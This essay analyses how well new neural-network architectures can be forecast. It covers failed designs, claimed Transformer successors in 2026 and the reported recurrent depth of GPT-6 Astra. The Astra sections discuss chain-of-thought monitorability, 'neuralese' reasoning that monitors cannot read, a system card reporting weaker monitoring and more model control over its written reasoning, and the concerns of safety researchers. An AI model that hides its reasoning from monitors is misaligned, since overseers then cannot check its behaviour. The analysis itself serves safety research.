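The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict the results of 288 changes to machine learning systems, of which 269 were usable. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

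All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus predicted about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster who is unsure should make predictions less extreme than the results, and a perfectly calibrated one with the same R² would have predicted only 0.49 × 2, or about 1.0. Opus was slightly too bold on average, because when it predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain was about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the results. A forecaster who relies on such predictions should expect a real breakthrough to look like a fairly good idea among many others.

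The ideas in that study were also routine changes to mid-ranking solutions from data science competitions, half of them intended to make the score worse, so the study did not test whether a model could recognise a new architecture. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent language-processing papers, proposed 415 small experiments of their own, predicted which would succeed and ranked them. Their predictions beat a simple base rate, but there was no clear evidence that picking a model's top-ranked experiment was better than picking the first one it wrote down.

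Forecasting where a field will go next is more like noticing new directions than knowing which will succeed. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on 52 topics up to a cutoff date, asked for up to five ideas at a time and checked the ideas against later papers. Qwen2.5, a fairly small open model, scored higher than GPT-4.1. Its forecasts were also broader, which may have helped, because a vague idea is more likely to match a later paper.

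## Checking the signs against proposals that did not take over

Capsule networks (2017), neural differential equations (2018), Mamba (2023) and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (2024) all excited researchers, but none has displaced the leading architecture in a major field. These four well-known designs allow a rough check on whether failures showed the same signs as the breakthroughs.

### Three designs that stalled

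Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues designed capsule networks to fix a weakness of convolution, which detects the parts of an object but retains little information about how they fit together. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, whose length represents the probability that a part is present and whose direction represents properties such as position and angle. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) describes the hope that capsules would form trees in which parts join into whole objects.

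Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the next layer. In the algorithm from *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), a capsule first divides its output equally among them. The network then measures how well each prediction matches the combined result, adds that match to the connection's score, and uses a softmax to turn the scores into new shares. These steps then repeat. Suppose a nose capsule can send its output to "face" or "house", with matches of 0.8 and −0.2. The share going to "face" rises from 50% to 73%, and to 88% if the next round gives the same matches.

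The 2017 capsule network got only 0.25% of MNIST digits wrong, but its error on CIFAR-10 photographs was 10.6%, when the best convolutional networks were near 3%. The repeated routing was also slow. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) gives this slowness as the reason capsules were impractical for large tasks such as ImageNet.

Neural differential equations extend residual connections. A residual network computes hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ), which looks like one step of a numerical method for solving a differential equation. In 2018 Ricky Chen and colleagues at the University of Toronto shrank the steps to zero, which gives dh/dt = f(h, t), and let a standard solver set the number of steps. Training no longer had to store every layer's output, so its memory use did not grow with depth. On MNIST their network had an error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual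 network with nearly three times as many parameters.

The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS. But the solver tended to need more steps as training went on, which made the networks slow. People now use them mainly for scientific modelling and irregularly timed data. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion used in image generation, also trains a network of this kind.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a separate curve for each connection and adds up the results, whereas an ordinary network learns weights and passes the weighted sums through a fixed curve. A network can even multiply two numbers using only sums and curves, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

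Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) in April 2024. They reported that, on small problems from mathematics and physics, error fell faster as KANs grew than as ordinary networks did. They also reported that KANs were usually ten times slower to train. That July, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared the two designs using the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on everything except fitting formulas.

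### Mamba and the hybrids

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. By mid-2023 researchers had proposed dozens of cheaper substitutes, and none had displaced ordinary attention outside a few niches. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, was a more serious challenger. It is a state-space model, which carries a state of fixed size from one token to the next:

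hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the input, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every step. In Mamba they depend on the current input, so the model can learn what to store and what to forget, much as an LSTM does with its gates. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba generated text five times as fast as a Transformer, and that a model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size.

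The fixed-size state is also Mamba's main weakness. A Transformer can look up a phone number from 50 pages earlier, while Mamba can recall it only if the state still holds it. When Nvidia researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters in 2024, pure Mamba models did worse than Transformers on tasks that required copying or learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 56 layers beat the Transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 benchmarks.

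Hybrids have since spread. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes variants of state-space models and linear attention as part of mainstream architectures. Linear attention drops the softmax, which lets the network keep a running summary instead of a separate record of every past token. Developers can also convert a trained Transformer into a more efficient design. Zancato (2026), in *Can we change an AI model’s architecture without retraining it from scratch?*, describes an Amazon method that does this for less than 1% of the original training cost, with up to twice the throughput.

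Mamba is a false alarm as a replacement for the Transformer, but state-space layers could still join the broad list as a component, like attention in 2014. This is hard to judge mainly because several leading developers don't publish their architectures.

### How the failures score

The table scores the four designs on the same six signs used for the breakthroughs. In the last two columns, a "yes" counts as 1 and a "partly" as 0.5, so the maximum is 4.

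| Sign | Capsules | Neural differential equations | Mamba | KANs | Failures | Breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with a partial fix | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3 | 4 |
| Several groups, same idea | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Advantage grows with scale | No | No | Partly | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hardware fit | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | 2.5 |
| Quick replication and spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 2.5 |
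| Staff, money or leaks | No | No | Partly | No | 0.5 | 1 |

Many of these scores are judgement calls. Mamba gets a "partly" for scale because its advantage grows with the length of the text, which isn't the same as growing with training compute. KANs get a "yes" based on results from small mathematical problems, but a steeper slope means little if the test is far from the intended use.

Quick replication looks like a poor predictor here because of how the cases were chosen. These failures are famous because many people tried them. Thousands of obscure proposals failed without anyone replicating them, and including them would make quick replication look much more predictive. Hardware fit best separates the proposals that took over from those that did not, since capsules, neural differential equations and KANs were all slow on the available chips.

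### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change a forecast:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | breakthrough) / P(sign | failure)

Suppose a proposal starts with a 2% chance of becoming a breakthrough, and it shows a sign that was present in every past breakthrough and in one in five failures. The sign multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5, from 2 to 98 to 10 to 98, which raises the chance to about 9%. Among 1,000 proposals with the same starting chance, all 20 future breakthroughs would have the sign, but so would 196 of the 980 failures.

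None of the six signs in the table reliably separates the proposals that took over from those that did not. Hardware fit multiplies the odds by 2.5, which raises a proposal's chance of taking over from 2% to about 5%. Mamba's score on this sign is disputed because it needed specially written code to run fast. Counting its hardware fit as partial would raise the factor to 5 and the chance to 9%.

Small samples also make a perfect record look better than it is. If the example's rates came from four breakthroughs and five failures, Laplace's rule would estimate them as 5/6 and 2/7 instead of 1 and 1/5. The factor would then fall from 5 to 2.9, and the chance after seeing the sign would fall from 9% to under 6%.

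Multiplying several signs together would overstate the probability, because the signs overlap a lot. A design that runs well on ordinary chips is easier to replicate, and a design that many people have replicated attracts money. Two signs with a factor of 5 each would raise 2% to 34% only if they were independent.

### Retesting published improvements

Famous failures are poor evidence of how often ordinary proposals succeed. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, with models of about 220 million parameters. Most brought little or no improvement. Many of the changes that did help were minor, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

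*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with larger models. Researchers at Tencent trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, which leaves 19 changes. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.

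The baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations higher. With 19 comparisons, though, a one-in-twenty threshold would give at least one false positive 62% of the time if no change had any effect. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, two changes remained significantly better than the baseline and five remained significantly worse.

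The best, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points. The other, HybridNorm, became unstable at 3 billion parameters and did not finish training with any of three seeds. So one of the 19 changes passed both tests, and its small gain fits the modest effects that Gundlach and colleagues measured for most single components.

The study also found that training loss, which researchers usually use to measure how a design scales, can be a poor guide to benchmark accuracy. A model that replaced the softmax with a different function had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower.

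But this kind of test can also reject good ideas. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, and different settings might have stabilised HybridNorm. They also left out designs that replace attention, such as Mamba, so their results are better evidence about small improvements than about successors to the Transformer.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

The researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether the Transformer will keep its lead. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

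Forecasters on two sites have given quite different odds. On Metaculus, a 2024 question by will_aldred and elifland asks whether Transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks on that date. The forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, when 19 people had taken part. On Manifold, which uses play money, *Is attention all you need?* stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% on 19 April 2026.

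Part of the gap may come from uncertainty about what "Transformer-like" means. According to a comment on Manifold, Rush said that a mixture-of-experts model counts as a Transformer as long as its experts are Transformers. Another commenter asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The reply was that a hybrid would count if the added parts were not breakthroughs by themselves, which is hard to judge for Mamba.

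The definition in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* sounds stricter, but it leaves unclear whether Jamba is a Transformer. It counts a model as a Transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing of information between tokens. Only a small minority of Jamba's layers are attention layers, so Jamba seems not to be one. But some state-space models are mathematically very close to linear attention. If Mamba layers count as attention, then Jamba is a Transformer, and so is pure Mamba.

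Frankle will very probably win under any broad reading of "Transformer-like". A Transformer with recurrent depth would surely qualify, and so would most hybrids. He could therefore win even if the leading models differ substantially in architecture from those of 2020. This makes the wager better evidence about whether attention survives than about whether breakthroughs occur.

### The claimants of 2026

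Several organisations presented possible successors in 2026. They range from a model with published weights to a company with no public product.

**Intern-S2-Mobius** keeps attention but changes where the model stores knowledge. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has its own feed-forward network, which researchers often regard as the layer's store of facts. Mobius joins these networks into one large memory that every layer can use, so a late layer can retrieve something that a Transformer would have stored only in an early one.

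The team trained a Mobius model and a Transformer from scratch, each with 7 billion parameters. Mobius matched the Transformer's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after 62.6% of the training data. This is the best evidence for any of the claimants, but it covers one benchmark at one size. It also shows a saving in data, not compute, and the shared memory makes each pass through the network less efficient.

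The more striking result is harder to interpret. The team converted Qwen3.5-35B, a model with 35 billion parameters, to the new design and trained it further. The converted model answered questions nearly four times as fast as the original and averaged 67.9 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 65.1 for the original. Most of the speedup came from shorter chains of thought. On one algebra question, the original used 2,364 tokens, about half of them to repeat and check its work, while the converted model used 516.

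But the converted model had also received about a trillion more tokens of training, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, any of which could have shortened its answers. One biology score rose from 3.8 to 51.4, which looks much more like the effect of relevant training data than of a shared memory. The team acknowledges it has not established why the reasoning got shorter.

**Pathway** calls its design, the Dragon Hatchling or BDH, a post-Transformer architecture. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) compared it with Transformers in the style of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued in an interview with Lorica (*What Comes After Transformers?*, 2026) that Transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience and that writing out a chain of thought is not the best way to reason.

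Pathway's newer model reasons without writing out its steps. It reads a few worked examples into a recurrent memory, then repeatedly updates an internal state before giving an answer. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-1, puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model has only 150 million parameters and solved 118 of 400 puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts at each. Each puzzle took 0.85 seconds on a chip rented at $3 an hour, which comes to about $0.0007.

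OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, scored 34.2% for $0.04 a puzzle. That is 57 times Pathway's figure, or about 11 times after Luna's price cut in July. The comparison favors Pathway, because its figure covers only hardware time and its model was trained specifically on such puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Luna is a general model. Engdahl and colleagues describe an independent audit that reproduced the score, but the auditors were co-authors on the paper. Pathway has kept the model's exact design secret.

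In their own follow-up tests, the model sorted up to five objects almost perfectly after seeing examples with two to four, but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. BDH also uses linear attention, so this "post-Transformer" design might count as a Transformer under the definition on Manifold.

**Core Automation** has the least public evidence. Jerry Tworek founded it with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini. Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026) reported that the company had no commercial product as of May. The founders want a model that keeps learning after release. Today's models can use new information in a prompt, but lose it when the conversation ends. Fine-tuning lasts longer, but can damage what the model already knew. Tworek wants to build a third way of learning into the architecture, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese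 report on an interview with both founders. Neither insists on abandoning the Transformer completely.

The company clearly shows one of the six signs. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million and had hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tworek also argues that the search might go better now. In an interview summarised by 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, he said that new architectures used to cost too much to try, and that AI coding agents have made the experiments far cheaper. This is plausible, but cheaper experiments would help his competitors just as much.

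**Jev**, from TypeSafe AI, does a narrower job. It chooses among answers that a programmer has defined in advance, such as "refund" or "no refund", and gives a probability for each. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the company's founder, credits a new architecture, a new training method and a way of producing all outputs at once. The company claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, 40 to 200 times faster than leading language models on suitable tasks.

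Almeida's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true only in that Jev can't invent an answer outside the list. It can still pick the wrong one. Jev's speed is weak evidence of a better architecture, since any model saves time by not writing text. BERT, a Transformer from 2018, can sort a message into fixed categories in a single pass.

### Telling a successor from a false alarm

The four claimants need different control experiments. For Mobius, the control is the original Qwen model given the same extra training without the shared memory. For Pathway, the obvious control is a Transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, and for Jev it is a Transformer trained to choose from the same fixed answers. Core Automation would have to publish a design before anyone could devise a control for it.

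A result that favoured the new design in one of these experiments would show that the architecture helps, but the advantage would also have to last as models grow to suggest that the design could replace the Transformer. A convincing test would cover at least a hundredfold range of compute, with equal effort spent on tuning each design. If the compute-equivalent gain fell from 3 to 2 to 1.3 with each tenfold increase in compute, the design would probably be a false alarm. A rise from 1.3 to 2 to 3 would justify a much larger test, ideally run by a group with no stake in the outcome and measuring performance on a wide range of tasks as well as loss.

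Suppose 90% of true successors would pass such a test, as would 3% of false alarms. These rates are guesses, but if they were right, passing would multiply the odds that a proposal is a true successor by 30, raising a 2% chance to 38%.

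## A recent test: recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after a news report that the model uses recurrent depth, the last entry on the broad list. If the report is right, a frontier model now uses an idea from 2018, and forecasters can check what warning there was. Much of the evidence is indirect, because OpenAI said little about the architecture at the time.

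### How a looped Transformer works

An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped Transformer sends the stack's output back to the start and runs the same layers again before it produces the next token. With k layers and L loops,

depth = k × L

The model performs as many sequential steps as an ordinary model with k × L layers, but it stores only k layers of weights.

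Suppose a text lists everyone's mother, and a model is asked who Ann's mother's mother's mother is. A stack of two layers can look up one mother per pass. The first layer finds the right sentence and the second retrieves the name, so one pass gets from Ann to Beth. Without loops, the model would have to write "Beth" and then "Carol" before it could answer "Dora". With three loops, the same two layers reach Dora at a depth of 2 × 3 = 6, and the model doesn't have to write the intermediate names.

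Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an essay by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026 that runs the same 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Its layers have about half as many weights as those of a model with 44 separate layers, but it does about as much computation and needs as much memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens. A third loop improved the model slightly, but not enough to justify running it.

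Looping alone therefore reduces the number of weights more than the amount of computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings that large probably require an additional technique, such as letting easy tokens leave the loop early, as in a 2025 design that Raschka describes.

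### Loops within a token and memory between tokens

In an ordinary Transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a written token, so long reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. A loop can also return results to the bottom layer without writing them as text, but only for a fixed number of passes per token. A model that carries its internal state from each token to the next, as an LSTM does, can keep doing this throughout the text. Researchers call reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read "neuralese".

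The table compares four designs that each produce 1,000 tokens. The last column gives the length of the longest chain of layers that information can pass through without becoming text.

| Design | Layers of weights | Layer runs per token | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 22 layers, run twice | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| 44 layers, run once | 44 | 44 | 44 |
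| 22 layers, final state passed to the next token | 22 | 22 | 22,000 |

By this count, looping 22 layers twice is no worse for readability than building a 44-layer model, while passing the state along is hundreds of times worse. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a more careful measure of this kind, which distinguishes today's language models, even heavily scaled-up ones, from designs that carry unreadable state through an entire text.

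*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that a looped model can save memory by letting different loops share storage for keys and values. The first loop at one token might then read what the sixth loop stored at the previous token, so the unwritten chain of computation could keep growing as the text gets longer. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way.

### From 2018 to August 2026

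Dehghani and colleagues published the Universal Transformer in July 2018, but looping stayed a minor research topic for years. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (February 2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues presented Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats one block as many times as the user wants. They argued that it could capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. They trained it with an average of 32 loops, and it could use 64 when it ran.

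Two warnings about unreadable reasoning followed within months. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, "neuralese recurrence and memory" replaces or greatly extends the models' written reasoning in March 2027. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it. Their argument relied on information being able to return to earlier layers only through the chain of thought, but a loop lets information return without being written out.

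If Astra does use loops, it arrived six months before the scenario's date, but with a much weaker change. The scenario describes a model with a long-lasting private train of thought, while a few loops only add some computation before each token. Counting this as a forecast that came true early would be too generous.

Later looped models used far fewer loops than Huginn. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from 2 September 2026, Ouro used four in 2025, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. One 2026 study found that plain looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. An AI model compiled the post's literature summary, and the post's author had not read most of the papers.

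By August 2026, recurrent depth had some of the signs that preceded earlier breakthroughs. Several groups were working on it, and it ran on the same hardware as other Transformers. But there was no clear evidence that its advantage grew with scale. Mamba had looked at least as promising by the same signs and had not displaced the Transformer, so a forecaster would have had little reason to pick out recurrent depth, and even less reason to expect it in September.

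### The report and the response

The technology publication The Information reported on 1 September that Astra used recurrent depth. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the publication's source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

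Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to this statement. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

The statement limits k × L but gives neither number. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the real figure). Astra could then have 50 layers that run four times, 100 that run twice, or 200 that run once. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four loops. Pachocki also did not explain how he counted depth, which matters if loops share storage between tokens.

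Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had written that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki's figure did not fully reassure him, because he worried that the number of loops might be easy to raise later. He wanted to know whether Astra would perform much better with more loops, whether its unwritten reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model.

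Research on small models is mixed on whether loops can be added after training. Huginn could use more loops than it normally had in training, but other researchers found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. If the second result also holds for large models, OpenAI could not simply add loops without more training.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was more concerned about the precedent. He told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard for readable reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Like Greenblatt, he feared what would happen if OpenAI pushed the technique further.

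Researchers also disagree about how much unwritten depth is acceptable. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, has proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without writing something readable. A pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits like this are far too loose. The experts on circuit complexity he has asked so far agree that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. On that view, even doubling the depth matters.

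### What the system card shows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out evidence monitors needed. When Astra wrote as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the difference disappeared, but some remained in a few tests.

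The card also reports that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning looks like. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this increase. That does not rule out that the architecture helped shorten the reasoning.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping shortened Astra's written reasoning. He argues that a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, uses 80% more tokens than its stronger sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is hiding its reasoning. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole reduction to looping. But looping could have helped make Astra stronger, and a monitor has less to read whatever the cause.

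Three days after the release, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave other reasons why readable reasoning was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also better at managing their reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Did Astra's abilities jump?

The most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark…* that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. The table gives this and other results from OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column shows the best score the announcement lists for a model from another company.

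| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

On the Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol and 4.5 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But MindStudio, a software vendor, says that Astra set a record on another broad measure, Epoch AI's capabilities index.

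The 99.9% also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The higher score came from a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so the 37-point difference is not evidence about looping. Even 62.7% is about twice the best score from another company, which is a large jump, but the benchmark is too new to show how many years of past progress that jump equals.

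A more relevant test of recurrent depth is how well Astra does when it writes no reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured this with 37 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 could handle tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, and Astra could probably handle ones that take 15 to 40 minutes. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 39% to 77%. An earlier forecast by the same group put this time horizon at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra may be more than three years ahead of the forecast.

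The horizon is only a rough estimate. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the short-answer tasks, this assumption lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The plausible range for GPT-5.5 was also wide, from under a minute to about an hour. The improvement over GPT-5.5 is more certain than its size, because Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

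*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a separate test on long chains of arithmetic, in which each step depends on earlier ones. Without written reasoning, Astra solved chains about four times as long as the next-best OpenAI model could. Astra could sometimes guess the result without doing every step, but its lead was still about threefold on new versions of the test that made guessing harder.

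### Why the architecture's share is unknown

These results fit a deeper model, but they don't show that depth caused them. In earlier work on open models, the length of task a model could do without writing doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, a tenfold rise, from 3 minutes to 30, would take 3.3 doublings, or 1.3^3.3 ≈ 2.4 times as many layers. If GPT-5.5 was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be 2.4 times as deep as GPT-5.5 and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. Extra depth could therefore explain the whole improvement without contradicting Pachocki.

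Recurrent depth could also explain very little of the improvement. The 1.3 figure is uncertain, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Better pretraining, which Pachocki mentions, would improve answers given without written reasoning at any depth. One estimate in the discussion of Astra is that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. A model with 7.25 trillion parameters would then match an ordinary one with 10 trillion, which is a valuable saving but hardly enough to raise a score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

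Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of recurrent depth. OpenAI says Astra came from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Raschka points to reports that the company bought tens of thousands of Macs on which models could practise using software. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's data, training compute and parameter count compare with Sol's.

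Two control models would answer most of the question. The first would have the same k layers and the same training but run the layers only once, which would show what the loops add, including the effect of their extra computation. The second would have k × L separate layers, which would show how much performance the model loses by reusing weights. Training either at Astra's scale would be very expensive, but even smaller versions would be much more informative than Astra's benchmark scores.

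### Three warning times

The Universal Transformer was introduced in July 2018, just over eight years before Astra's release. Few safety researchers could have used that time to prepare, because nothing in 2018 distinguished recurrent depth from the many ideas that were never widely adopted.

The July 2025 paper on readable reasoning gave about 14 months' warning. It identified what was at risk clearly enough to justify work on better monitoring, whatever the next architecture turned out to be. But it did not predict which company would adopt loops, or when.

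The Information's report gave two days' warning. OpenAI was already using Astra internally by then, so the report gave no warning if internal use counts as the end point. The warning was also shorter than the three days that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had to test a near-final version, according to OpenAI.

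## Working out how much warning safety work can expect

Astra came with eight years, 19 months or two days of warning, depending on whether the count starts at the publication of the idea, a convincing demonstration or the press report. The figures differ because a new architecture emerges in stages. Someone publishes the idea, a demonstration convinces outsiders that it works, a developer uses it in a frontier model, and the public finds out. At each stage, safety researchers know more about what is coming but have less time to prepare.

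### How long each stage has taken

Convolution, the LSTM and diffusion came to dominate fields that had no frontier models in today's sense, so "use" for these designs means the point when they became the default or reached the public.

| Design | Idea | Convincing demonstration | Use | How the public learned of it | Idea to use | Demonstration to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, photographs | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | Published papers | 24 years | 1 year |
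| LSTM, speech | 1997 | 2013 | 2015 | Google's announcement | 18 years | 2 years |
| Transformer, language | June 2017 | June 2017 | May 2020 | Published paper | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Diffusion, images | March 2015 | June 2020 | April 2022 | OpenAI's announcement | 7.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Recurrent depth, language | July 2018 | February 2025 | September 2026 (reported) | Press leak | 8.1 years | 1.6 years |

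The breakthroughs took between three and 24 years to get from idea to use, with a median of eight. Getting from demonstration to use took between one and three years, with a median of just under two.

The shorter lag depends on what counts as convincing. If only large images count, diffusion's demonstration came in May 2021 and its lag was 11 months. Using BERT instead of GPT-3 as the end point cuts the Transformer's lag to 16 months. Recurrent depth is the weakest entry, because Huginn, the looped model of February 2025, was small and did not show that loops help at the frontier. Someone convinced only by the looped models of July 2026 had about two months' warning. Even the 1.6 years in the table overstates the warning, since OpenAI must have settled on Astra's design well before releasing it.

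### Which lag safety researchers can use

In the years after an idea is published, safety work that would help with any design is more useful than preparing for that particular one, because nobody knows which of thousands of ideas will matter. A convincing demonstration leaves few enough candidates to justify more specific work, though Mamba also had a convincing demonstration and did not displace the Transformer.

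Preparing for every promising design can still be affordable, even if most are false alarms. Suppose ten designs a year reach a convincing demonstration in small models, and one of them is later used in a frontier model. A safety team could spend two months of one researcher's time on each, running its monitoring tools on a small version and noting which ones fail. That comes to 20 months of work a year, or less than two full-time salaries, with 18 of those months spent on designs that no frontier model uses. Larger investments could wait until a design passes larger tests.

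### What may shorten the wait

Computing power is the clearest difference from the past. Scott Alexander notes in his Astral Codex Ten post that ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and argues that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They would not have to repeat that scaling for a new design. According to Raschka, Nvidia's chief executive said Astra was trained on about 100,000 chips. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster could repeat GPT-3's training run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in under an hour and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks.

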